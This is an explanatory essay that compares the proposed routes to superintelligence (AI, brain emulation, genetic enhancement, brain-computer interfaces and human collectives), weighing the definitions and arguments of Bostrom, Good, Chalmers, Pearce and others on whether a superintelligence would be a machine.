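# Will superintelligence be a machine? Artificial intelligence compared with the other routes to superhuman intellect

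## What superintelligence means and which routes to it have been proposed

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every cognitive field. Nobody has shown that one exists, and researchers disagree about whether one ever will. Those who expect one have proposed several routes to it. Engineers could build a thinking machine or copy a human brain into a computer. Biologists could raise the intelligence of living people, surgeons could connect brains to computers, or people and machines could form a network more intelligent than any of its members. Many researchers expect the first superintelligence to be a machine. Whether they are right depends partly on how superintelligence is defined, and not all definitions set the same threshold.

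### Where the line lies

Later writers often start from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but Bostrom did not count it as a superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* because it is smart only at chess. He also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but Bostrom held that they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one human brain, as with the scientific community's inability to hold a real-time conversation.

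Bostrom's definition does not specify what a superintelligence is made of. It could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or a culture of brain tissue. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) adds a human brain "augmented with extra circuitry". The definition does not require consciousness either. If it required a computer, it would decide in advance whether superintelligence will be a machine.

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), as Wikipedia quotes it, Bostrom dropped the word "best" and wrote of an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every domain that matters. Read literally, that is a lower bar, because a system could far outdo ordinary people at physics, law and chess and still lose to the top physicist, lawyer and chess player. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sets a higher bar in *Superintelligent*, requiring a system to outperform all humans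 by a significant margin in every cognitive domain, except where it already plays perfectly. In noughts and crosses, for example, perfect play against a competent child ends in a draw, and greater intelligence can't change that.

Two other definitions apply only to machines. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the older term, "ultraintelligent machine", in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), meaning a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", even the cleverest. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three levels in *The Singularity* (2010). "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A machine slightly cleverer than any person who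 ever lived would therefore be AI+ but far from AI++. Bostrom's "much smarter" falls somewhere between such a machine and AI++, but he doesn't quantify it.

Chalmers's scale depends on being able to compare the intelligence of very different systems, which he grants a critic might deny. He also counts a brain copied into a computer as AI. Comparing the routes requires a narrower definition, so in this report artificial intelligence means machine intelligence that people design or train rather than copy from a particular brain.

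### The intelligence explosion

Good cared about this threshold because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Since humans designed it, it could design a machine better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever need to make.

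Good's argument implies that each machine will build a better one, but not how much better. If each successor is 10% better on some agreed measure, the gain after 25 generations is more than tenfold. If the improvement instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, every machine still builds a better one, but the total gain levels off at about 21%. In 2015 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested that exponentially growing complexity might stop AI research at a wall that human intelligence may also face (quoted in Brundage, 2015, *Taking superintelligence seriously*). The result could be computers as smart as people with quick access to far more knowledge, which Bengio thought very different from superintelligence. He offered this as an informed guess, and Good's expectation of runaway growth is no better supported without evidence about how quickly the gains shrink.

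### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A human mind running a million times faster than normal would do about eleven and a half days of thinking every second.

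A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, such as a vast research organisation that splits a problem into parts and works on them all at once. Leo and Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum encyclopedia entry, *Collective superintelligence*, gives Bostrom's criterion that its overall performance across many very general domains must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system. Today's firms and universities don't qualify, because they are themselves current systems. For some tasks, adding people also helps less than making one person faster. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one.

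A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do intellectual work that other animals cannot. A chimpanzee, for example, could not follow a geometry proof even if it had more time.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined a dog's mind sped up enormously and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would ever amount to one human insight. He plainly expected the answer to be no. He called a human mind that was merely faster "weak superhumanity" and distinguished it from a "strong" kind that he admitted he could not describe precisely. Chalmers stipulates the same boundary, so extra speed with no other relevant change does not count as extra intelligence.

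The dog example is a good warning, but a dog is an imperfect stand-in for a fast human because dogs do no research. Even in a thousand years, a dog would not try to build a better mind. A fast human could spend the extra centuries studying how minds work and then improve one. Bostrom distinguishes what a form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do by first creating another form. On his account, the three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach. Speed alone may therefore fall short, but how far short depends on whether the accelerated mind can already do science.

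If it can, speed and quality could compound. Chalmers considers a machine that needs two years of its own thinking time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The successor also needs two years of thinking, but this takes it only one calendar year, and the next generation takes six months. The total calendar time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds four years. Chalmers says that an infinite series of generations is physically impossible because no processor can keep doubling its speed forever, but he takes the sum as a reason to think that such a process might continue until it reached physical limits.

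### Neurons, trained models and IQ

The routes to superintelligence start from brains, from computers or from populations of people, so a few basic ideas come up again and again.

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse if they add up to enough. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron influences the next, and much of what a brain learns seems to be stored as changes in the strength of these junctions. Bostrom's 1998 paper gives round figures of about 100 billion neurons in the human brain and 5,000 synapses per neuron, or about 500 trillion synapses in total.

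A trained AI model is a very large mathematical function whose basic design is loosely based on the brain. It is a network of simple units that take in numbers, multiply each by an adjustable "weight", add up the results and pass a number on. The weights start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The standard way to calculate these adjustments is backpropagation, which traces the error back through the network. In 1998 Bostrom thought that backpropagation worked well only up to a few thousand artificial neurons and scaled badly beyond that. Developers have since used it to train models with hundreds of billions of weights. A language model spends the first long stage of training learning to predict the next piece of a text. Training produces a list of weights,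 which anyone who has the file can copy.

IQ is a score on a set of reasoning tests, scaled so that the average person gets 100. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around the average, and on IQ tests one SD is 15 points. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, roughly one in 44 scores above 130, and about one in 30,000 scores above 160. A treatment that added one SD would lift an average person above about 84% of the population. The scale ranks people against other people, so it is of little use for measuring an intellect beyond that of everyone who has taken the test. A figure such as "IQ 1,000" has no clear meaning.

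### Five routes

Artificial intelligence is the route in which people design or train a machine. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom distinguishes a mathematical approach that works from first principles, a brute-force approach that relies on huge amounts of computing, and neuromorphic AI, which uses principles of how the brain works without copying a whole brain.

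Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into a computer model accurate enough to behave as that brain would. As Bostrom describes it, technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, slice it thinly and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Software would then trace the neurons and their connections to produce a map, or connectome. Programmers would combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a powerful computer. Bostrom thinks this needs very advanced technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

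Biological enhancement raises people's own abilities through means such as genetic selection, genetic engineering, and drugs for memory and concentration. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, adds more modest measures such as better infant nutrition and less pollution.

A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Proponents hope that a close enough link would let a person use a computer's memory and speed as if they were the person's own.

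The collective route is to improve networks and organisations of people. Scientific journals, peer review and the internet already help people think better together, and on this route better tools and institutions would help them much more. Some members of these groups might be computers.

### From one route to five

Good's 1965 paper considered only machines as a route to superintelligence. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

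Vinge widened the field in 1993 with a list of four means by which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvements to the natural human intellect

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and about four years of that period remain. He based his estimate mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which three of the four means depend. He complained that people who talk about superhuman intelligence usually picture an AI project, and he thought that amplifying humans was very likely the easier route.

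Bostrom's 2014 book compared five paths: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Three of them closely match items on Vinge's list. The main addition is emulation, which Vinge had not listed separately, though a copied brain that ran fast enough might count as one of his "awake" computers. The distinction between emulation and AI matters because only emulation needs a detailed scan of a brain, and a breakthrough in one might not advance the other.

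Bostrom also treated the paths as connected, while judging AI the most plausible of them. The diagrams in *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* include arrows from biological enhancement and from networks to both AI and emulation. Another arrow runs from emulation to neuromorphic AI, since engineers could learn how to imitate a brain from a failed or partial attempt to copy one. Bostrom concluded that successful human enhancement could bring forward the day when machines overtake even enhanced people, because smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science.

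## What the claim about machines says, and what counts as a machine

"Superintelligence will be a machine" can mean two things, because a brain copied onto a computer is a machine but not AI. The broad claim is that a superintelligence will run on built hardware, which includes brain emulations. The narrow claim is that it will be AI rather than a copy of a particular brain. Both claims are about the form a superintelligence would take if one appeared, so someone who doubts that one ever will can still accept them.

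If the narrow claim is true, so is the broad one, but the broad claim can be true when the narrow one is false. Suppose someone gives AI a 60% chance of producing the first superintelligence, emulation 20%, and routes that run on living brains the remaining 20%. They should then give the broad claim 80% and the narrow claim 60%. If a breakthrough in brain scanning led them to move ten points from AI to emulation, the narrow claim would fall to 50% and the broad claim would stay at 80%.

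Some well-known arguments for machine superintelligence support only the broad claim. Writing in The Conversation, Bostrom listed emulation among the paths to machine intelligence, so his prediction there that machines will one day have superhuman intelligence doesn't favour AI over copied brains. Chalmers used an even wider category, stipulating that people with brain implants, or with minds extended by outside technology, count as artificial. His conclusion that there will be AI++ could therefore come true through a person with brain implants. He does give one reason to favour the narrow claim. Beyond a certain point, making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent, so getting well past the human level would probably require altering the copies or switching to another method.

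### First, furthest or most

"The most likely form of superintelligence" is ambiguous too. It could mean the form that arrives first, which depends on how quickly research advances, or the form that can become most capable, which depends on physical and design limits. It could also mean the form that ends up doing most of the thinking, which depends on what it costs to run, how easily people can make more of it, and how much work they hand over to it.

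Different routes can come out ahead on different readings. *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises a future he considers in which there are two transitions, first to emulations and then to AI. Suppose a laboratory scans the brain of a brilliant engineer and runs many copies at a thousand times human speed, the speed of the upload Bostrom used to illustrate "weak superintelligence" in his 1998 FAQ. Each copy does a thousand years of work in one calendar year, and the copies use that time to design an AI that outdoes them in every field and costs less to run. Emulation has then arrived first, but AI goes further, and once businesses switch to the cheaper system, AI also does most of the thinking. The broad claim is right on all three readings, while the narrow claim is wrong only about which form comes first.

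The most capable form of intelligence might not do most of the thinking either. It could be so expensive that its owners run it for an hour a month, while billions of cheaper, less intelligent systems do nearly everything else.

Writers who seem to disagree about machines may be interpreting the claim differently. Bostrom said in The Conversation that nobody knows which path will reach superintelligence first, but he was confident that the ultimate limits of machines far exceed those of a biological cortex "however far enhanced". Chalmers suspected that enhancement which keeps a biological core is at best a first stage, because living tissue processes information slowly and the brain's layout may impose limits of its own. Neither would have to change his mind if genetically enhanced people arrived before any superintelligent machine. *SRG 4*, the reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter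 on the biological and collective routes, summarises his view as "ultimately" most of the routes probably lead to machine superintelligence, which evidence of rapid progress in gene editing would not refute.

### Five hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply to a data centre or an unaided human, but mixed systems need a further test. One practical test is to imagine removing either the living part or the built part. The superintelligence is a machine if its superhuman ability would survive without the living part, and biological if the ability would survive without the built part. If the ability needs both parts, the system is a hybrid and doesn't clearly count for either side.

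An emulated human has no living part, so the broad claim covers it both before and after engineers modify it. The narrow claim is harder to apply. A light edit, such as better memory, leaves a copy of a particular person, and if that copy were the first superintelligence, the narrow claim would be wrong. But engineers might go on to replace the learning rules, add regions that no human brain has and delete the person's memories, which would leave something closer to neuromorphic AI. No exact point separates the two, so the classification should depend on whether the copied structure or the new design accounts for the superhuman part of the performance. Chalmers argues that a copy needs modification to get far past us, so the emulations most likely to be superintelligent are also the hardest to classify.

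A computer built from living neurons is hard to classify because people assemble it but its working parts grow. It could count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, but whether it counts as a machine depends on what "built hardware" means. Chalmers offered a rough test under which a system is biological if it has an organic composition based on DNA, and neurons in a dish meet it. Biological is the better classification here because much of the case for machines rests on features that such a computer lacks. Its cells signal no faster than those in a brain, and nobody can duplicate what they have learned by copying a file. If such a device became the first superintelligence, both claims should count as wrong, even though a factory made it.

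Chalmers's rule is too broad for the case of a person whose implant does most of the thinking. If any nonbiological component makes a mind artificial, then a physicist who thinks with the help of a laptop may already be a partly artificial system, and the broad claim becomes close to trivial. A more useful test is to take away one part at a time. If surgeons removed the implant and it still solved the same problems on a laboratory bench, the implant would be the superintelligence. Both claims would then be right if its software was trained AI, but only the broad claim would be right if it held a copied brain. If the implant could do nothing without the person's judgement, and the person had only ordinary intelligence without the implant, the two together would be a hybrid, regardless of how much of the thinking each did.

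A company run by people and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) may not be an intellect at all, which has to be settled before asking whether it is a machine. Bostrom's 1998 objection about real-time conversation would be weaker if the agents shared a memory and could answer for the whole firm within seconds. His later category of collective superintelligence also leaves room for such a group. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, one reader proposed that a team of people with better and better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first reader agreed, but argued that AI alone would have large gaps in several fields and that its abilities would go unused without human initiative.

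Initiative alone doesn't make the firm's staff part of the superintelligence, just as a client who commissions a proof hasn't proved anything. If the staff supply only requests, the AI agents are the superintelligence and both claims are right. But a superintelligence has to excel in practically every field, so if the firm reaches that standard only because its staff cover what the agents can't do, the superintelligence is a hybrid.

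Finally, a genetically enhanced scientist might build the first superintelligent AI. Both claims would then be right, because the AI would run on built hardware and nobody would have copied it from a brain. Genetics would have helped superintelligence arrive sooner, as Bostrom expects human enhancement to do, but the superintelligence itself would still be an AI. If the scientist were already superintelligent herself, however, the first superintelligence would be biological.

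### How high the bar is

Whether she qualifies depends on the threshold. The essay *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above the human mean, nominally an IQ of 205. On a bell curve, about one person in a trillion is that far above the mean, so the chance that any of the roughly eight billion people alive is already there is below 1%. Such a person would be superhuman by any ordinary standard.

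She would still be close to other humans by Chalmers's standard. About one person in a billion is at least six SDs above the mean, or about eight people alive today. A person at seven SDs would be less than one SD, or 15 IQ points, ahead of any of those eight. AI++ requires a lead like a human's over a mouse. No test measures that lead in IQ points, but it is very likely more than 15.

Even a very high IQ would not show that an enhanced person was superintelligent. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) considers enhanced people with IQs of 300 or more, over 13 standard deviations above the mean. IQ only ranks people against one another, so nobody knows what such a person could do. A reader in the *SRG 4* discussion also pointed out that even someone three standard deviations above the mathematician John von Neumann would lack the time and memory to be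 an expert in every field. Such a person might master any one subject better than anyone alive and still fail Bostrom's test of "practically every field".

On the other side, *The range of human intelligence*, a page by the AI research group AI Impacts, concludes that the range of human ability seems large compared with the space below it, judging by performance on tasks people care about. Human brains are extremely similar, so small physical differences can evidently matter a great deal in practice. Going a few SDs beyond the current best might then achieve more than the mouse comparison suggests. AI Impacts also says that no general measure is meaningful across all possible minds, so it is impossible to say exactly how far seven SDs falls short.

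Which route comes first could therefore depend on how superintelligence is defined. If it means being clearly more intelligent than anyone alive today, enhanced humans are serious candidates to be first, and *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* reports Bostrom's view that biological enhancement alone might yield a weak form. If it means AI++, enhanced humans would have to keep improving for much longer. Another reader of *SRG 4* rewrote Good's argument with people in place of machines, so that an "ultraintelligent person" produces even better people. The logic carries over fairly well, but the timing doesn't. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* allows at least 20 years for enhanced children to grow up and start contributing to science. An enhanced computer scientist could spend those years building a machine.

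Whichever threshold one picks has to stay fixed at present human standards, as Chalmers stipulates. Otherwise enhanced people would raise the human maximum, so by definition none of them could exceed it.

### Is the contrast a false dichotomy?

One objection to the whole comparison is based on hybrids. The philosopher Pearce (2012) wrote in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that the contrast between biological and artificial intelligence "may prove another false dichotomy". He expects people to build AI chips into genetically enhanced brains, and to use AI to simulate changes to their own genes before making them. Better AI would help people improve themselves, and the improved people would drive the next round of improvements. Pearce therefore thinks our future is more likely to be "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis" than replacement by machines.

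Pearce is right that some systems will fit neither category, as the implant and the company show. But a few unclear cases don't make the distinction useless, and he relies on it himself. In the same essay he separates two "radically different conceptions" of superintelligence, rewritten biological descendants and nonbiological machines. He also argues that digital computers lack the consciousness that a full superintelligence would need, which makes sense only if one can tell a digital computer from a brain.

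A partnership between brain and chip may not stay balanced either. Suppose an implant begins by doing a tenth of a person's thinking, and its capacity doubles every year while the brain's stays the same. After ten years the implant could do more than 99% of the thinking. Pearce would object that the brain won't stay the same, since he expects adults to edit their own genes without waiting for a new generation, but he accepts that software is faster to run and far easier to copy, edit and test. The brain might stay important if it had to approve every step, but then the pair could work no faster than the brain, and a similar chip with no person attached could overtake them.

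The routes also merge during research. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* argues that sufficiently advanced neuroscience would make uploading possible, and that a full understanding of the brain's algorithms would let programmers run them directly on silicon. On that argument, there is only a narrow range of futures in which enhanced humans take off without machines doing so earlier or at about the same time. This kind of merging makes a machine more likely, so Pearce's objection doesn't cover it.

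*Biological superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, draws the line by design instead of material. It uses "biological" for any superhuman intelligence whose functional architecture closely resembles the human brain's, whatever it runs on. This definition includes emulations, neuromorphic AI and people with implants. The grouping suits a post about safety, because its author believes that brain-like minds would avoid the problem of controlling an alien mind. It is less useful for predicting which route will win, since an emulation shares its architecture with a brain but gets its speed and its ability to be copied from the computer.

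Pearce's objection would invalidate the question only if the leading superintelligence were a hybrid that needed both its living and its built parts, and if it stayed ahead of every machine that worked without a brain. Such a hybrid is conceivable, but its living part would have to keep contributing something that no machine could supply.

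## Whether a machine could be superintelligent at all

Some philosophers think that living brains do something no machine could do. If they are right, no machine will be superintelligent, however fast or cheap computers become. Chalmers argued the opposite in *The Singularity*, using numbered premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

### Three premises and an exception

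Chalmers names the premises equivalence, extension and amplification:

- There will be a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
- If there is such a machine, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than any human.
- If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, or superintelligence.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

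Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they already have to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban on research or a lack of interest could each do this. An upper limit on intelligence would not count, because then the systems would lack the ability. If anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater, the argument would be trivial, since it would amount to saying that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

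In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Prinz (2012) objected that the argument proves "both too much and too little". If superintelligence is likely, he reasoned, then it has probably arisen already, and we are probably living in a simulation whose makers will destroy us before we can threaten them. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers answered that he thought most simulations would run unobserved and pose little danger to their makers, so the makers would have no reason to end them. Destruction is also one of the defeaters the argument allows for, so the argument stands even if Prinz is right about our fate.

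Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with the emulation argument. The brain, like every other organ, appears to be a machine in that it is made of parts that obey physical laws. People will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour. A simulation that behaved as a human does would have human-level intelligence.

None of this requires a theory of how thinking works. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander claimed that designers would need complete knowledge of their own minds. Chalmers replied that they could copy a brain by brute force first and work out the theory afterwards by experimenting on the copy. In response to those who think the brain is too complex to copy, he allowed the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for any remaining structure that matters, and a third for the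 body and its surroundings. He admitted that these estimates were "seat-of-the-pants", but the argument only requires emulation to succeed within centuries, so slow progress today barely weakens it.

The most direct objection is that the brain is not a machine. A dualist might hold that a nonphysical mind influences the neurons in a way no one can imitate. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness. He sees little evidence for this version of it but doesn't consider the matter settled.

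### The argument from evolution

The emulation argument supports only the broad claim, because an emulation is a copy of a brain. Chalmers's second argument for the equivalence premise also supports the narrow claim. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. Any intelligent beings would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. So our existence may not tell us whether intelligence evolves easily or only by extraordinary luck. If it took such luck, the fact that evolution produced intelligence gives engineers little reason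 to expect that they can too.

How serious this is depends on an unresolved dispute about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand, each in a numbered room, and you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so you should be about 99% confident of heads. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat your existence as evidence for the hypothesis with more people in it. That makes tails 100 times more likely than heads before you learn your room number, and learning it brings the odds back to even.

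The self-indication assumption practically rules out extreme luck in evolution, because easy evolution would produce far more observers like us. Someone who accepted it would bet ten billion dollars against a cent that extreme luck wasn't needed, even if all the other evidence favoured extreme luck by a trillion trillion to one. That is a very strong conclusion to draw just from our existence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence isn't evidence either way, and we have to rely on the evolutionary record.

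The most useful evidence in that record comes from animals outside our own lineage, since humans could have existed without them. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved complex memory and tool use, and crows and elephants each did so separately. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolving fairly clever animals from simple nervous systems evidently doesn't require astonishing luck. But all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so the origin of neurons could still have been a fluke. Their brains might also work in ways that don't extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to law.

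The timing of evolution also provides evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Intelligence may require several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. If so, on the rare planets where every step happens in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap left at the end. Shulman and Bostrom put Earth's habitable period at about 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. Four hard steps would leave about that much time on average. With seven, only 21% of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did, and with hundreds, almost none would have. The same model implies that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. However, even a small number of hard steps could include one that almost never happens, so the timing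 doesn't rule out that intelligence on Earth depended on a single extremely unlikely event.

Even if luck played no such part, engineers couldn't simply rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in a one-year run would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and a century of growth at the rate they quoted would only just reach the bottom of that range. Engineers could need far less computing power if they selected only for intelligence, whereas evolution also selected for resisting parasites and finding food. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the requirement by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

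In his reply, Chalmers accepted that these doubts make the evolution argument secondary and leave the emulation argument as the main support. I think he was right, because the emulation argument doesn't depend on how much luck evolution involved.

The human brain now exists, however improbable it was, and people can try to copy it. But the performance of existing AI systems is better evidence for the narrow claim.

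### Gödel, rules and understanding

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas held that a human can see that this statement is true, though a machine following those rules can't prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose later argued on similar grounds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary program can reproduce.

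A common reply is that a person can see the statement is true only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody has shown that people know this about whatever rules describe their own reasoning. Chalmers also thinks the Gödel arguments fail, but he has a reply that works even if they succeed. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism. If the brain uses unusual quantum processes, engineers could in principle build a machine that uses them too, though it would not be an ordinary computer.

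Another commentator, Selmer Bringsjord, argued that AI could never lead to AI++ because an ordinary computer could never create a system that goes beyond ordinary computation. Chalmers replied that AI++ need not go beyond ordinary computation. If human brains are ordinary computers, then so are mouse brains, and ordinary computers can differ in intelligence as much as a mouse and Einstein do. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the limit of what an ordinary computer can achieve.

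Hubert Dreyfus objected in 1972 that human thought doesn't work by applying explicit rules to symbols. This was a serious problem for programmers trying to write the rules of intelligence by hand, but it is much less of a problem for trained neural networks, whose abilities are spread across their weights. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanism of roughly this kind. Chalmers also doubted that direct programming would succeed.

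John Searle and Ned Block raised a different objection. They argued that a computer might reproduce everything a brain does and still have no mind. In Searle's best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to answer questions in fluent Chinese, without understanding his answers. Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up replies prepared in advance for every possible conversation.

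Chalmers sets this objection aside by defining intelligence entirely by behaviour, including what a system would do in situations that haven't arisen. This makes the claim about superintelligence testable without a theory of consciousness. It also keeps the part of the claim with the largest practical consequences, since a machine that produced superintelligent science would change the world whether or not it understood anything.

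The definition has drawbacks. It leaves open whether a superintelligent machine would have experiences, and whether a person whose brain was copied would survive as the copy. It also counts Block's machine as intelligent. That matters little in practice, because the machine would have to store too many conversations. A conversation of 100 words with ten options for each word has 10¹⁰⁰ versions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A more practical problem is that no finite set of tests can show what a system would do in every other situation. A student who has memorised the answers to a thousand exam questions looks like an expert on those questions but may fail a new one. How a system works inside therefore still matters as evidence of how it would behave in untested situations.

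Chalmers argues that some machines would be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to signals in exactly the same way, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness vanished suddenly, it would have to depend on a single neuron or an even smaller part. If it faded gradually, the person would at some point have hardly any experience left, yet sincerely insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe, and concludes that consciousness would remain throughout. But the argument covers only machines that duplicate a brain's organisation. A trained AI model does not, so it does not show that AI would be conscious.

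### Pearce's argument from consciousness

Pearce argues that real superintelligence must be "full-spectrum", and he would not accept a purely behavioural definition. He gives six provisional criteria. One is the mathematical and verbal ability that IQ tests measure, and he agrees that faster computers will increase it. The other five are a unified perception of the world, a unified self, an understanding of other minds, a sense of what matters, and an ability to explore many kinds of conscious experience.

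Pearce's case against digital computers begins with the binding problem. Different parts of the brain process an object's colour, edges and motion, yet a person sees a single moving object. Some brain injuries disrupt this, leaving people unable to see motion or to take in more than one object at a time. He doubts that separate neurons could form one subject merely by exchanging signals, just as 1.3 billion people would not become a single mind however they were connected. He conjectures that the brain unifies experience through quantum coherence, in which many parts briefly share one physical state. An ordinary digital computer doesn't do this, so on his view it has no unified experience and no self to improve.

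Pearce then has to show that a lack of experience would limit what a machine can do. He compares such a machine to a brilliant scholar who was born blind and can't know what seeing is like. Since experience is part of the world, he argues, a mind that can't investigate it from the inside is ignorant of something fundamental and so can't be superintelligent. He also argues that a machine without experience would struggle to predict people, and that if it had to calculate the physics of their brains, it would need longer than the age of the universe.

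The second argument is weaker, because there are much simpler ways to predict people. Pearce grants that statistics and past behaviour allow fallible predictions. Language models have since learned from text to discuss people's feelings and intentions, although nobody has established whether they have any of their own. The argument about the blind scholar is harder to dismiss, but it depends largely on what superintelligence means. A machine with no conscious experience could still outperform every human scientist at predicting what people will report when a surgeon stimulates part of the brain. It would fail Pearce's test but could pass Bostrom's, which doesn't require consciousness.

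The quantum conjecture is also far from established, as Pearce acknowledges. He cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that coherent states in the brain last less than 10⁻¹³ seconds. A neuron firing 200 times a second, about the maximum Pearce gives, has five milliseconds between pulses, about 50 billion times longer. Pearce suggests that the brain generates a rapid sequence of these brief states, like the frames of a film, and that experiments with molecular interferometry could test the idea. Even if experiments found such states, he would still need to show that they contribute to thinking and that engineers couldn't reproduce them in hardware. If engineers could reproduce them, his argument would exclude only conventional computers. Pearce thinks it "safest to be agnostic" about whether nonbiological robots will ever match these human abilities.

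### Extendible methods

A machine that only matched an average person would fall well short of superintelligence. Chalmers's extension premise depends on an "extendible method", a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. He expects machine learning to qualify, because developers could improve a human-level system's learning algorithm or train the system for longer. He expects artificial evolution and direct programming to qualify too.

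Ordinary biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but parents have no obvious way to get better at it and so have cleverer children. Brain emulation alone has a similar limitation, because copying an average person's brain more accurately would still produce only average intelligence.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that a small, finite extension is enough, because the method only has to get from human level to slightly above it. The more intelligent systems it produces can then invent new methods. This reply also applies to the biological routes. If genetic selection or editing could produce one person more intelligent than anyone alive today, it would extend reproduction as far as the premise requires, and Chalmers explicitly allows for that possibility.

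Genetic selection may not be easy to extend. Pearce describes mice that learned better after researchers gave them extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in memory, but the mice also seemed to become more sensitive to pain. Researchers must also wait for a child to grow up before they can fully judge a change made before birth. Pearce expects heritable gains to take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. Genetic selection may therefore meet the definition but take longer than the few decades Chalmers allows.

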